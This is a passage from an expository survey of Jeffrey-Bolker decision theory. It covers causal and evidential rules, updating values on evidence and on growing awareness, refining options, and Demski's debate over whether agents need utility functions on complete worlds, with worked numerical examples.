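Hájek also shows that a ban on such probabilities would spread to other propositions. If a man believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, he can't have a probability for her worrying without having one for his going. Similarly, in the twin dilemma, if the player acts nice with probability r and p is 0.9, her twin acts nice with probability 0.9r + 0.1(1 − r) = 0.1 + 0.8r. So if she assigns probability 0.5 to her twin acting nice, she must assign 0.5 to acting nice herself. The causal rule uses the probability of the twin's act, so a causal theorist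 can't easily accept the ban either, although the player can still argue that acting nasty is better whatever her twin does.

Joyce agrees that an agent should never reason "I will probably do this, so I should", but he thinks the theory already prevents this, because an act's value doesn't depend on its probability. This is true of the evidential rule, as the example of the move showed. But under the causal rule, an act's probability can affect the probabilities of the states. In Death in Damascus, suppose Death predicts correctly 90% of the time and the man is 80% confident that he will go to Aleppo. The probability that Death is in Aleppo is (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.74, so Damascus looks safer. If he becomes confident of going to Damascus instead, Aleppo looks safer.

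In Joyce's account, an agent's beliefs about her decisions are self-fulfilling. As she comes to see moving as better, she becomes more confident that she will decide to move, and this confidence helps to make it true. She can therefore ignore her earlier evidence about what she is likely to do. Liu and Price think this leaves little real disagreement between Joyce and Levi. Joyce counts an intention as partly a belief and Levi's side doesn't, but both distinguish a person's view of her own present choice from an ordinary prediction. The distinction is still under discussion. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) defends the view that a person may conclude from her reasons for an act that she will do it, without first gathering evidence that she is likely to.

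The dispute matters more for Jeffrey's algebra than for the evidential rule. If we follow Frank Ramsey and treat conditional probabilities as basic, we can use the risk of a flood given that the woman moves to calculate the value of moving, without knowing how likely she is to move. But we can't calculate the value of "I move or I stay" without that probability. Bolker's theorem requires a value for that proposition, so it doesn't apply to an agent who has no probabilities for her own acts.

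### Recent arguments about the causal rule

Arif Ahmed and Adam Elga have raised a problem for causal decision theory using deterministic laws of nature. Let D be a deterministic theory that an agent confidently believes. Let H be the proposition that the distant past was such that, if D is true, she will raise her hand now. Fusco describes two bets:

- In the first, raising her hand wins a prize if D is true, and keeping it down wins the same prize if D is false.
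- In the second, she wins a large prize if H is true, whatever she does, and a small bonus for keeping her hand down.

It seems the agent should raise her hand in the first bet because she is confident of D. A causal theorist will want her to keep it down in the second, because she can't change the past. Elga proves that no single set of suppositions supports both choices if the agent never supposes that she acts contrary to what D and the past require.

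If she supposes that she raises her hand, D can be true only if H is true, so H is at least as probable as D. If she supposes that she keeps it down, H can be true only if D is false, so H is at most as probable as not-D. For her to favour raising her hand in the first bet, D must be more probable on the first supposition than not-D is on the second. H is then more probable if she raises her hand than if she keeps it down. If the prize is large enough compared with the bonus, she should also raise her hand in the second bet.

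Fusco replies that the two bets give the agent different reasons to act, so her probabilities may change in different ways as she deliberates, whereas the proof assumes that both sets of suppositions start from the same probabilities. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment concludes that neither theory is right as it stands, because Newcomb problems support the causal theory and Ahmed's cases support the evidential one. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells reject the principle that an agent should always choose a causally dominant act, but defend taking both boxes on other grounds.

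Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that people could face a Newcomb problem in real life. The predictor only has to be accurate enough for the two rules to disagree, and Neal describes ways to do this with statistical patterns and existing technology. He argues that people should take both boxes in such cases. But he thinks near-perfect prediction would require simulating the person's thoughts. If such a simulation would be conscious, a person who is choosing can't tell whether she is the simulation.

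Neal concludes that the causal rule then favours taking one box. For example, suppose the chooser thinks there is an even chance that she is the simulation, and cares about what the real person wins. If she takes one box, there is a 50% chance that her choice causes the predictor to put in $1,000,000 and a 50% chance that it costs her $1,000. Critics could object that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, since her choice might cause the prediction.

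Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that both sides claim their theory performs better without defining good performance. He proposes measuring how well a population would do if education or policy made everyone follow a given theory. In Newcomb's problem, the timing would matter. Teaching people to take one box before the predictor examines them could win them $1,000,000 each, but teaching them afterwards would only cost them $1,000 each. Such a measure makes the dispute clearer, but the two sides would still have to agree on what to measure.

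### Good news and good choices

Broome's defence of Jeffrey's theory as a theory of valuation doesn't depend on which side of this argument is right. He accepts that the player in the twin dilemma ought to act nasty. But acting nice would still be better news for her, and Broome counts this as a natural sense of "better".

He relies on this sense when he combines people's preferences. Both twins prefer the news that the player will act nice, so by the Pareto condition society should prefer it too. It is hard to apply the condition to their choices, because in Savage's theory each twin would treat the other's act as a state, and the only prospects both could rank would be combinations of their two acts.

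Broome claims that causal decision theory can't represent this sense of "better". This is true of Savage's theory, but not of every causal theory. Gibbard and Harper calculated both quantities, and called the one based on conditional probability "value" and the other "utility".

The player would do worse if a friend tricked her into acting nice without affecting her twin. She would get 5 instead of 7 if her twin acts nice, and nothing instead of 1 if her twin does not. Acting nice is good news only when it comes from a way of thinking that she shares with her twin. In Jeffrey's algebra, "I act nice because a friend tricked me" is a separate proposition with its own value. If the trick leaves her twin with an even chance of acting nice, that proposition is worth 2.5, although "I act nice" is worth 4.5.

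## How do values change when an agent learns something or draws new distinctions?

Because an event's value is a probability-weighted average, an agent's values change when she learns something, even if she cares about the same things as before.

### Learning that something is true

Suppose the woman who may move to the coast becomes certain that her home will flood wherever she lives, and learns nothing else. Two of her four cases remain: moving and being flooded, worth −20, and staying and being flooded, worth −10. Moving used to be worth 4 and staying −4, so her ranking of the two has reversed.

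These numbers still use the old zero. Moving and staying are equally likely given a flood, so the certain proposition now has value −15. Adding 15 to every value returns the certain proposition to 0 and puts moving at −5 and staying at 5. Staying now counts as good news because she already expects a flood.

Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, defines a conditional value that gives these numbers directly. If the certain proposition has a value of 0, the value of X given A is

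V(X|A) = V(A and X) − V(A).

For example, V(M|F) = −20 + 15 = −5, and V(not-M|F) = −10 + 15 = 5. An agent who learns A for certain, and nothing more, should adopt her old probabilities and values conditional on A as her new ones.

Bradley illustrates the subtraction with the example of a picnic. The news that there will be a picnic and that it will be sunny is worth more than the two pieces of news separately, because each makes the other better. Its value equals the value of learning that it will be sunny plus the value of then learning that there will be a picnic. He also gives an argument from trade, which he admits is rough because people can't easily buy and sell truths. Suppose a woman would pay 3 for A to be true and a further 2 for X once she had A, but values the two together at 6. A trader could sell her the pair for 6, buy the parts back for 5, and keep the difference.

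Jeffrey, Sobel and Joyce use a simpler definition, in which the value of X given A is V(A and X). Both definitions rank options in the same order under any one supposition. Bradley prefers his own because it separates the value of X from the value of the supposition. Someone who decides to get fit may come to like a long walk to work without changing how much she values phoning her mother on the way. But on the simpler definition, the value of the phone call given the walk has to rise with the value of the walk.

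The subtraction also makes values misleading to compare across suppositions. Staying is worth 5 to the woman given a flood and −2.5 − 3.75 = −6.25 given no flood, although she would much rather stay without a flood than with one. Joyce wants numbers that allow such comparisons because he thinks an agent needs them to choose an act. Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, replies that choosing an act doesn't require them. In Joyce's example, a man must choose between birdwatching and surfing without knowing whether his friend will bring binoculars or a wetsuit. He can value each combination of activity and equipment from his current point of view, then average the values of the combinations for each activity.

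### Learning without becoming certain

People often learn things that leave them unsure. Suppose the woman hears part of a radio report through static, and her probability of a flood rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Jeffrey's rule for such cases keeps the probabilities conditional on F and on not-F as they were, and changes only the weights. If P′ is her new probability, then

P′(X) = P(X|F)P′(F) + P(X|not-F)P′(not-F).

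Bradley's companion rule for values averages the old values of the parts with the new probabilities, and then resets the zero:

V′(X) = P′(F|X)V(X and F) + P′(not-F|X)V(X and not-F) − k,

where k = P′(F)V(F) + P′(not-F)V(not-F). In the example, k is (0.6 × −15) + (0.4 × 3.75) = −7.5. Bradley describes k as the amount by which the world has turned out better or worse than the agent believed. The table shows the results for three probabilities of a flood.

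| Probability of a flood | Moving, old zero | Staying, old zero | Moving, new zero | Staying, new zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | −4 | 4 | −4 |
| 0.6 | −8 | −7 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −20 | −10 | −5 | 5 |

Staying becomes better once the probability of a flood passes 5/9, or about 0.56. The woman can reverse the change as long as that probability stays below 1. If she later learns that the report was about another town, she can apply the same rule with a probability of 0.2 and get her old values back.

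Other evidence changes a conditional belief. Bradley once learned that magpies with young in the nest may dive-bomb intruders. This changed his opinion of what a magpie would do if it had young, but not of how likely it was to have any. The current flood map changes the woman's beliefs in the same way if it shows a risk of 0.6 at the coast and leaves the risk at her present home at 0.2. Measured from the old zero, the value of moving falls to −8 and the value of staying remains −4. If the two are still equally likely, their average, −6, becomes the new zero, so moving is now worth −2 and staying 2.

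They may no longer be equally likely, though, because a woman who sees that map will probably become less inclined to move. In Bradley's example of this problem, a man turns down a trip to the seaside because his friends will want to go sailing, which he dislikes. Then he hears on the radio that high waves are keeping all boats ashore. The trip now looks attractive, because he would most like a day at the seaside with his friends and no boats. But his friends have probably heard the same report and stayed at home, and he would least like to be at the seaside alone, so he stays at home too. The report first changed his belief about what his friends would do if they went, and that gave him a reason to change his belief about whether they had gone. No formula prescribed the second step, and Bradley regards these rules as aids to judgment that can't replace it.

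### Deciding, and changes in value itself

Making a decision also changes an agent's probabilities, which led Wolfgang Spohn and Bolker to put a puzzle to Jeffrey. If the woman decides to move and is certain that she will, "I move" has the same value as the certain proposition. They asked whether she has then lost her reason for moving.

Bradley's formula shows that she still prefers moving to staying by the same amount. Suppose her original numbers hold and her probability of moving rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The old values now average (0.9 × 4) + (0.1 × −4) = 3.2. With that average as the new zero, moving is worth 0.8 and staying −7.2. Moving is closer to zero than it was, but it is still better than staying by 8. Once she is certain of moving, there is no alternative left to compare it with. Jeffrey's answer was that her indifference at that point depends on her already carrying out the act.

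The rules so far start from a change in belief. Bradley also gives a more general one, which starts from new probabilities and new values for the cells of a partition B1, ..., Bn. The new value of X is the sum, over all the cells, of

P′(Bi|X) × [V(X and Bi) + V′(Bi) − V(Bi)].

Each part of X gains or loses as much value as the cell that contains it. Suppose the woman's probabilities stay the same, but floods come to bother her less and she raises the value of F from −15 to −7. To keep the certain proposition at 0, she must lower the value of not-F from 3.75 to 1.75. The cases with a flood gain 8 and those without one lose 2, so moving with a flood is now worth −12 and moving without one 8. The value of moving as a whole is still (0.2 × −12) + (0.8 × 8) = 4, because she thinks a flood is equally likely wherever she lives.

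All these rules require that the agent's conditional values given each cell stay the same. The woman might mind floods less because she no longer cares about her furniture, which she would take to the coast. The value of a flood there may then rise by more than the value of a flood at her present home, and the rule gives the wrong answer. Bradley proves that if conditional values stay the same, conditional probabilities do too, so probabilities need no separate requirement. He also shows that an agent with coherent, unbounded preferences, whose conditional preferences given each cell don't change, must revise her probabilities and values in this way. The requirement can fail when the way someone learns a fact has its own effect on her. A person who discovers a poisonous snake in the house by standing on it will probably change more of her attitudes than the information alone would justify.

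### Lewis's argument about desire and goodness

David Lewis used updating to argue that a rational agent's desires can't match her beliefs about what is good. The thesis he attacked holds that the value of A, on a scale from 0 to 1, equals the agent's probability that A is good. Lewis also assumed that learning A doesn't change A's value. Together these imply that A and "A is good" are probabilistically independent. But learning can make them dependent. Suppose they are independent and each has a probability of 0.5. If the agent learns that at least one of them is true, the probability that A is good rises to 2/3, while its probability given A stays at 0.5. Bradley and Stefánsson reply in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) that Jeffrey's theory contradicts Lewis's extra assumption, because a proposition that becomes certain takes on the same value as a tautology. They still reject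 the thesis, because probabilities can't exceed 1. If two friends are drowning, we can be 90% sure that saving Ann would be good and still value saving both about twice as much, which would require a probability of about 1.8. They propose instead that the value of A equals the expected degree of goodness given A. This works only if the set of worlds that count as good to a given degree can change as the agent learns.

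### Becoming aware of new possibilities

Conditioning redistributes probability among propositions the agent already has. In *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Bradley accepts the standard theory only for agents who are aware of all their options and of every possibility that matters to them. Real people are often unaware of some of these. They may have overlooked a possibility, such as whether there is milk in the fridge, or be unable to conceive of it, as an ancient Egyptian couldn't have wondered which smartphone has the longest battery life.

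Bradley distinguishes two ways an agent's awareness can grow. In refinement, the agent divides a proposition she already had. The woman might realise that moving to the coast could mean a house on the seafront or a flat on the cliff. In expansion, she discovers a possibility incompatible with all those she had considered. She might have assumed that she would either move to the coast or stay where she was, until a friend mentioned the mountains.

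For both kinds, Bradley proposed that new possibilities shouldn't change the ratios between old probabilities. Suppose a man thinks only two horses are running in a race, and gives Speedy a 0.6 probability of winning and Steady 0.4. At the last minute he hears of a third horse, about which he knows nothing. If he gives it 0.25, Speedy should fall to 0.45 and Steady to 0.3, which keeps their ratio at 3 to 2. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø named this rule "reverse Bayesianism". If the third horse then dropped out, conditioning on that news would undo the change and restore 0.6 and 0.4. Bradley justified the rule by arguing that people shouldn't revise an opinion without a reason, and the mere existence of a third horse is no reason to change the odds between Speedy and Steady.

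Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, raised an objection to this rule that Bradley accepts as "completely sound". In the example of the woman and the mountains, "I stay where I am" and "I do not move to the coast" amounted to the same thing for her until her friend spoke, and had a probability of 0.5. If she keeps the ratio between the probabilities of moving to the coast and staying, the two must remain equally likely. If she also keeps the ratio between moving to the coast and not moving there, the coast must keep its probability of 0.5. Staying then has a probability of 0.5 too, which leaves zero for the mountains.

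Her values raise the same problem. Suppose she settles on probabilities of 0.4 for the coast, 0.4 for staying and 0.2 for the mountains, which she values at 5 on her old scale. The average is now 1, and moving the zero there gives the coast a value of 3, staying −5 and the mountains 4. "I do not move to the coast" covers both staying and the mountains, so its value is their weighted average, −2. Staying and not moving to the coast both used to have a value of −4. Now their values differ, and her old attitudes don't determine which should count as the successor of the old proposition.

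Bradley adopts Joe Roussos's repair, which is to decide this before applying the rule. In the woman's case, staying seems the natural successor, because the mountains are a new possibility and not a way of staying. Bradley concedes that the rule still lacks a full account of how to make such decisions.

Mahtani proposes using people's dispositions towards propositions that have never occurred to them. If a person would have accepted a bet on something at certain odds, she arguably had a degree of belief in it all along. Bradley doubts that these dispositions can justify a belief. He imagines habitually accepting even bets about any unfamiliar thing whose name begins with "q". This habit would give him no reason to be 50% confident that quetzals can fly when he first hears of them.

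Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson reject reverse Bayesianism as a general requirement. In one example, a person wonders whether the foreign film at her local cinema will be a thriller or a comedy. Then she realizes that the difficulty of the language matters too. She associates simple language with thrillers and knows that the cinema's owner has simple tastes, so she becomes more confident that the film is a thriller. Bradley would treat this as two steps: her awareness grows without changing the ratios between her old probabilities, and then she draws an inference from what she already knew. Steele and Stefánsson find this division artificial because nothing happens between the steps to prompt the inference. They conclude that there is no general rule for which opinions should survive a growth in awareness. Richard Pettigrew reaches a similar view by arguing that the usual arguments for conditioning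 support several different rules when applied to new awareness, so rationality constrains the response to new possibilities much less than the response to new evidence.

### Refining an option before choosing it

An agent can ask whether looking for new distinctions is worth the effort even without a rule for what to believe after finding them. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, answer this question within Jeffrey's framework. Their agent has a coarse algebra and a list of acts. She takes an act A and looks for two ways of doing it that she hadn't distinguished before. She can't say in advance what they will be, but she assigns probabilities to the possible results of the search. Each result consists of the values of the two ways, u1 and u2, and the probability q that she does A in the first way, given that she does A.

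London and Mohseni impose two conditions. The refinement reflection principle says that the present value of A equals its expected value after refinement:

V(A) = the expected value of qu1 + (1 − q)u2.

The search may raise or lower the value of A, but she can't expect it to do either. If she did, she should have changed V(A) already. Steele and Stefánsson proposed a similar principle for probabilities, on which an agent's present probability should equal the probability she expects to have after any growth in awareness she anticipates. The other condition is that she gives some probability to finding versions of different value.

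London and Mohseni prove from these conditions that refining a best act A has positive expected value. The better of two versions of A is worth at least as much as any weighted average of the two, and more if they differ in value and both weights are positive. The present value of A is the expected value of such an average, so the expected value of the better version is higher.

Suppose A is worth 4 and will divide into two equally probable versions. The agent thinks the versions are equally likely to be worth 9 and −1 or 5 and 3. The average is 4 in both cases, so the reflection principle holds. But if she can pick the better version, she gets 9 in one case and 5 in the other, or 7 on average, so the refinement is worth 3 to her.

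The theorem is about a best act because refining a worse one may achieve nothing. If an act worth 1 can only divide into versions worth 2 and 0, neither will beat a best act worth 4. But refining a worse act may be more useful than refining the best one if the worse act's versions could differ enough. An act worth 2 that was sure to divide into versions worth 10 and −6 would be worth 10 once the agent had refined it.

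### What the theorem assumes

The most important assumption is that the agent can choose the versions separately. The woman's move to the coast is also worth 4, and its better part, moving without a flood, is worth 10. She can't choose whether there is a flood, so drawing this distinction leaves her with 4. Finding out whether there will be a flood would raise this to (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × −10) = 6, because she would move if there was no flood and stay if there was. She could get 10 only if she controlled the river. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information can't lower the expected value of a rational agent's best choice, as long as her acts don't affect the states she learns about. London and Mohseni's theorem is about gaining control over details, and they acknowledge that an agent can often distinguish more possibilities than she can choose between.

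The gain also depends on what the agent would have done without refining. In the example, she was as likely to do A in the bad way as in the good way. Suppose instead that she would notice the difference once she began, and so would have a 0.9 probability of doing the version worth 9. Then A would be worth (0.9 × 9) + (0.1 × −1) = 8, and refining it in advance would add only 1. Thinking ahead helps most when people have to commit early, for instance by signing a contract.

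People sometimes have evidence about distinctions they can't yet describe, so it is less odd than it may seem for the agent to have expectations about them. A lawyer who has read many leases can estimate how often the small print contains something that matters, without knowing what it will be in the next one. Karni and Vierø (2016) defend a similar idea. From an agent's choices, they derive her beliefs about how likely she is to discover unknown consequences, and a utility for consequences she can't describe.

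London and Mohseni go further and suggest that an agent can discover entirely new acts by refining a catch-all proposition, "I do something I have not yet thought of". Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent could grasp a proposition covering every remaining possibility, since she would need some idea of the whole set to know what remained. They are more comfortable with a vaguer proposition that stands for whatever the agent suspects she has left out.

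An agent can also fail the reflection principle by being too optimistic about plans she hasn't examined. Suppose she values an act at 4, but on a closer look she would find two equally likely versions worth 3 and −3. After refinement, even the better version is worth less than 4, so the theorem's conclusion is false for her. Refining is still a good idea, because otherwise she would carry out an act worth 0 on average. An agent who is certain that she has overlooked nothing fails the other condition, so the theorem gives her no reason to refine, even though she may be the person who would gain the most from it.

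### When to stop

Drawing distinctions takes time and effort. London and Mohseni consider a series of refinements whose expected gains shrink steadily towards zero, and subtract the same amount, c, for the effort of each one. The best policy is to continue as long as the next refinement has an expected gain of at least c. If the gains are 3, 1.5, 0.75 and so on, and c is 1, the agent should refine twice, for a net gain of 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. If c were 4, she shouldn't start.

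The rule depends on gains shrinking with each new distinction. Suppose the next distinction would bring a gain of only 0.5 but would make possible another worth 4. If drawing each one subtracts 1, the pair has a net value of 2.5, but an agent who stops whenever the next gain is less than 1 would never reach the second. Inquiry often follows this pattern, because a dull question can lead to an important one.

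### Conflicts between values and between people

Refinement can sometimes settle a conflict between values without a decision about how much each one matters. Suppose a man must choose between telling a friend a painful truth, which is honest, and keeping quiet, which is kind. He may think of a way to tell the truth that is both more honest and kinder than anything he had considered. London and Mohseni prove that he has a positive chance of finding such an act if his beliefs leave room for one. Their result does not show how large that chance is.

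London and Mohseni also apply the model to zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player would gain by changing only their own. They take a game with two players and two acts each, and let one player refine an act into two versions. They conclude that the expected total payoff in the best equilibrium rises above zero if the changes in the two players' payoffs might not exactly cancel out. The total rises because the players sometimes agree about which version is better, and the other version is then no longer played. Their proof assumes more than the theorem states, namely that the changes in the two payoffs are not negatively correlated. The result doesn't apply to chess or poker, whose rules keep the game zero-sum however finely the players describe their moves. It also concerns only the total, so one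 player may end up worse off.

London and Mohseni illustrate bargaining with an arborist and a baker who both want the same rare orange. If they cut it in half, each gets half of what they want. Once they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, each can have everything they want. London and Mohseni model such cases with John Nash's solution to bargaining problems, which selects the agreement with the largest product of the two parties' gains. They conclude that both parties should expect to gain from refinement if they might care about different parts of the good, and that they gain most when their priorities are opposite.

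The proof assumes that neither party can lose under Nash's solution when new agreements become possible, but sometimes one does. Suppose the best available agreement gives each party 0.75, and a new one would give 1 to the arborist and 0.7 to the baker. The product of the two parties' values rises from about 0.56 to 0.7, so Nash's solution switches to the new agreement and the baker loses. The conclusion does hold if the seeds and the rind are equally valuable overall and the parties start from symmetrical positions. A larger product then means a larger average gain, and since neither party knows in advance which of them the new agreements will favour, both can expect that average.

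## Does an agent need values for complete worlds?

An agent can keep dividing an event into more detailed ones. Jeffrey's theory works without assuming that these divisions end in complete worlds, each with its own value, or that the values of ordinary events come from the values of such worlds. Its supporters and critics disagree about how much this matters.

### Two orders of explanation

Suppose for simplicity that there are finitely many worlds w, each with a probability P(w) and a utility u(w). On one view, the value of an event A is by definition the average utility of the worlds in which A is true:

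V(A) = [the sum of P(w)u(w) over all worlds w in A] / P(A).

The value formula then follows, because when A and B are exclusive, the worlds in "A or B" are those in A together with those in B. An agent who values events this way is always coherent.

On the other view, the agent has values for the propositions she thinks about, and V(A) isn't defined in terms of anything else. These values must satisfy the value formula. If the woman values moving at 4, moving with a flood at −20 and moving without one at 10, none of these numbers has to be used to define the others.

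As long as she distinguishes only four cases, both views give the same numbers. We can call the four cases "worlds" and treat the value of each as its utility. But "I move and my home floods" leaves open whether anyone is hurt, so, like Savage's swim, it is not a final outcome.

In an atomless algebra, every proposition is like this. Broome points out that such an algebra can't contain a proposition true in exactly one world. There are still worlds, since he pictures propositions as sets of them, but the agent has no proposition that describes one completely. If her algebra includes an endless series of coin tosses, she can rank "the first three tosses land heads, tails, heads" and any longer report, but each report leaves later tosses open. A complete description would have to list every toss, and its probability would be zero.

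### Starting from the agent instead of physics

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) argues for treating the values of events as basic. He criticizes a view he calls "reductive utility", on which each world is a physical configuration of the universe, such as a full list of where its particles are. On this view, a rational agent's preferences come from a utility function on these worlds, and the function is computable, meaning that a program could work out a world's utility from its description. Demski says he has met this view mainly in conversation and may be attacking a straw man.

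On the reductive view, someone who cares about beauty or consciousness needs a utility function that can detect them in a list of particles. Demski thinks an agent can have beliefs and values about anything she can think about. Tables and quarks have equal standing, because she infers both from what she senses. The woman can value a dry home without knowing which arrangements of particles would count as one.

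This is a good reason not to start from particles, but worlds don't have to be made of particles. One commenter suggested defining utility on an everyday description of the world, in terms of people and their homes, and treating physics as a more detailed model of how those things behave. Demski answered that people have no single everyday description. An economist's picture of society and a hippie's largely concern different things, and someone who sees the point of both may never finish reconciling them. Another critic wanted worlds to be the agent's own models of reality. Demski replied that an agent can always imagine a further fact that her model leaves out.

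Demski also thinks that requiring an agent to evaluate whole worlds is too demanding. A commenter objected that a person can have a utility function without imagining every outcome, just as they can understand the bell curve without imagining every real number. In the earlier dart example, the rule "one pound per centimetre" covers infinitely many landing points. A short rule can therefore give a utility to every world, but an agent may be unable to apply it.

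### A button she may never press

In Demski's example, an agent in a world that never ends can press a button on any day. Pressing it is worth 10 no matter when she does it, and never pressing it is worth −10. We can write each world as an endless string of digits, with 0 for each day without a press and 1 for the day she presses. The utility function is computable if some program can read the digits one by one, print the utility to any accuracy we ask for, and stop.

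No program can do this. Suppose a program reads a string of zeros, stops after 1,000 digits and prints −10. It would print the same number for 1,000 zeros followed by a 1, although that world has a utility of 10. Printing some other number wouldn't help, since every number is at least 10 away from 10 or from −10. A program that waited for a 1 would never stop if the zeros went on forever.

The agent can still have a value for her situation and update it each day. Demski supposes that she gives probability 1/2 to never pressing, 1/4 to pressing on day 1, 1/8 to day 2, 1/16 to day 3, and so on. After n days without a press, the remaining days have a total initial probability of 1/2^(n+1), compared with 1/2 for never pressing. Her updated probability of ever pressing is therefore 1/(2^n + 1).

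| Days without a press | Probability of ever pressing | Value of her situation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.33 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.78 |
| 10 | 1/1025 | −9.98 |

These values are easy to calculate even though the utility function on worlds isn't computable. Pressing now is worth 10, more than any value in the table, so an agent with these beliefs would press the button at once.

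The example shows that she doesn't need to compute the utilities of worlds. But the worlds still have utilities, and the values in the table are averages of them. A defender of worlds can therefore keep the utility function and give up only the requirement that it be computable. Several commenters thought this requirement unreasonable. One described a computer that runs a program and gives its owner a reward if the program ever halts. The owner can sensibly want the program to halt, though there is no general method for telling which programs do.

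Demski later said that he had combined separate points and "set up a false dichotomy for illustration". His points were that we can define both beliefs and values directly on events, and that an uncomputable utility function seems less strange if the agent never has to use it.

### The missing language and the random program

A reviewer whose critique was published with Demski's essay agrees that preferences shouldn't depend on the latest physics, but finds only a hint of a solution in Jeffrey's theory. The reviewer asks in what language the agent forms her propositions, and how observations change their values. Bradley's rules for revising values partly answer the second question. The first is harder, because the theory takes the algebra as given and doesn't explain how "my home floods" is related to propositions about water molecules. The woman needs to know this before she can check that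 her values for both are coherent.

The reviewer adds that we can solve the problem without giving up utility functions, and offers infra-Bayesian physicalism as an example. This theory replaces the agent's single probability distribution with a set of distributions. AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) discusses an agent who treats every other digit in a string as the toss of a fair coin. If two thirds of those digits are zeros, her single distribution is wrong, but a set could include the right one. The reviewer admits that the approach has problems of its own.

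The review also changes the button example. Suppose that a computer picks a program at random, by tossing a fair coin for each digit of its code, and presses the button on round n if the program halts after n steps. Let h be the probability that the program ever halts, and let h(n) be the probability that it halts within n steps. We can compute h(n) by checking a finite number of programs. But if there has been no press by round n, the probability of a later press is

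[h − h(n)] / [1 − h(n)].

If we could compute this, we could work out h, which is known as Chaitin's constant. No program can compute h to every desired accuracy. We can find lower bounds that rise towards h by running more programs for longer, but we can't tell in general how far below h they are.

This is a strong objection to the idea that valuing events makes uncomputable utility functions harmless. In his version, Demski sets the probability of "never" at 1/2, so nobody has to calculate it. The reviewer's agent has equally definite beliefs about every finite stretch of days, but she can't calculate the value of waiting.

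The reviewer doubts that we need preferences like these. Another objection in the discussion is that they may leave an agent without a best plan. Suppose pressing on day t is worth 10 − 1/t, while never pressing is still worth −10. Pressing on day 1 is worth 9, pressing on day 2 is worth 9.5, and each later day is worth more, so no day is best. Demski replied that he doesn't want a theory of rationality to rule out preferences that people might really have. Where there is no best plan, he would look for a limit on how much the agent loses through her mistakes.

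### Demski's preference for logical induction

Demski prefers to replace Bolker's axioms with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It works like a market in which programs trade bets on the statements, with prices set so that no trader can make unlimited profits at limited risk. In Demski's version, the agent can revise her values in any way that doesn't make her too easy to exploit. Her values are changing estimates of an uncertain quantity, and she needs no utility function.

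This suits an agent with limited time to think, because her estimates can conflict for a while before she corrects them. But it doesn't guarantee correct beliefs about uncomputable matters, such as whether a program ever halts. Demski accepts that if waiting has some benefit, such an agent could put off pressing the button forever while remaining confident that she will press it one day. He considers this belief coherent but concedes that the agent's builders might strongly object to it.

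Changing one number shows how such confidence could last. Suppose the probabilities for the separate days are still 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1/2, but the agent's probability of ever pressing is 0.9. As the days pass without a press, this probability falls towards 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, so the value of her situation approaches 6 instead of −10.

Demski says the Jeffrey-Bolker framework allows this, because it doesn't require probabilities to add up over infinite sequences. That is true of the value formula, which combines only finitely many propositions at a time, but Bolker's continuity axiom is stricter. If "never" just means "not on day 1, not on day 2, and so on", the value of "no press in the first n days" must approach the value of "never" as n grows. The agent can satisfy the axiom only if she treats "I press the button, but not on any numbered day" as a further possibility.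 Demski makes a similar comparison with nonstandard numbers, which are larger than every ordinary whole number but don't contradict the usual axioms of arithmetic.

### Recovering a utility function

Under Bolker's conditions, we can always find a utility function that fits an agent's known probabilities and values for events.

We first build worlds out of the agent's propositions. A list completely describes a world in the agent's terms if it includes, for every proposition in the algebra, either that proposition or its denial, and any finite number of its entries can be true together. Mathematicians call such a list an ultrafilter. Each proposition corresponds to the set of such lists that include it.

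Now let W(A) be P(A)V(A), as before. Both P and W add up over exclusive propositions, and a set of worlds with probability zero adds nothing to W. The Radon-Nikodym theorem, a standard result about measures, says that there is then a function u on worlds such that

W(A) = ∫_A u dP, and so V(A) = [∫_A u dP] / P(A).

The integral replaces a probability-weighted sum when there are infinitely many worlds, and V(A) is again the average utility of the worlds in A. Bolker uses this fact to point out that any two of P, V and W determine both the third and the utility function.

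The dart example illustrates the theorem. Landing between 20 and 40 centimetres from the left-hand end is worth £30, and so is landing between 29 and 31, or between 29.9 and 30.1. As the region around the 30-centimetre mark shrinks, the value of landing in it stays at £30, so £30 is the natural utility for landing exactly on the mark.

If the agent's values are bounded, we need neither Bolker's continuity axiom nor his complete algebra. When every value is within some number K of zero, W(A) is within K × P(A) of zero, and that is enough to apply the theorem to the lists. Even the agent who remains 80% confident of pressing the button has a utility function, although its worlds include some where she doesn't press it on any numbered day. Demski had heard that such a construction exists but hadn't seen it. He objected that ultrafilters are very far from anything an agent could construct, and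 that the resulting utility function may not be computable.

We can therefore describe any coherent agent whose values have limits as averaging a utility function over worlds. This description captures all of her preferences, even if she values events directly.

But the theorem doesn't settle which values are basic, and it leaves the utility of any single world undetermined. Suppose the dart thrower would win a million pounds for hitting the exact midpoint. The probability of hitting it is zero, so every region has the same value with the prize as without it. Someone who thinks the thrower's values come from the utilities of worlds must say that one of these utility functions is really hers, although we couldn't tell which from her attitudes to propositions. Her preferences alone usually don't determine even P and V, because of the rotation described earlier.

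If the value of an event is an average of the utilities of worlds, that explains why values should obey the value formula, since such averages always do. If the values of events are basic, the formula needs some other justification. But a derivation from worlds explains a person's values only if she formed them by averaging over worlds. The woman may have formed her value for moving by visiting the coast, and her value for a flood by living through one, in which case we construct her utility function afterwards.

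### What should the agent's model include?

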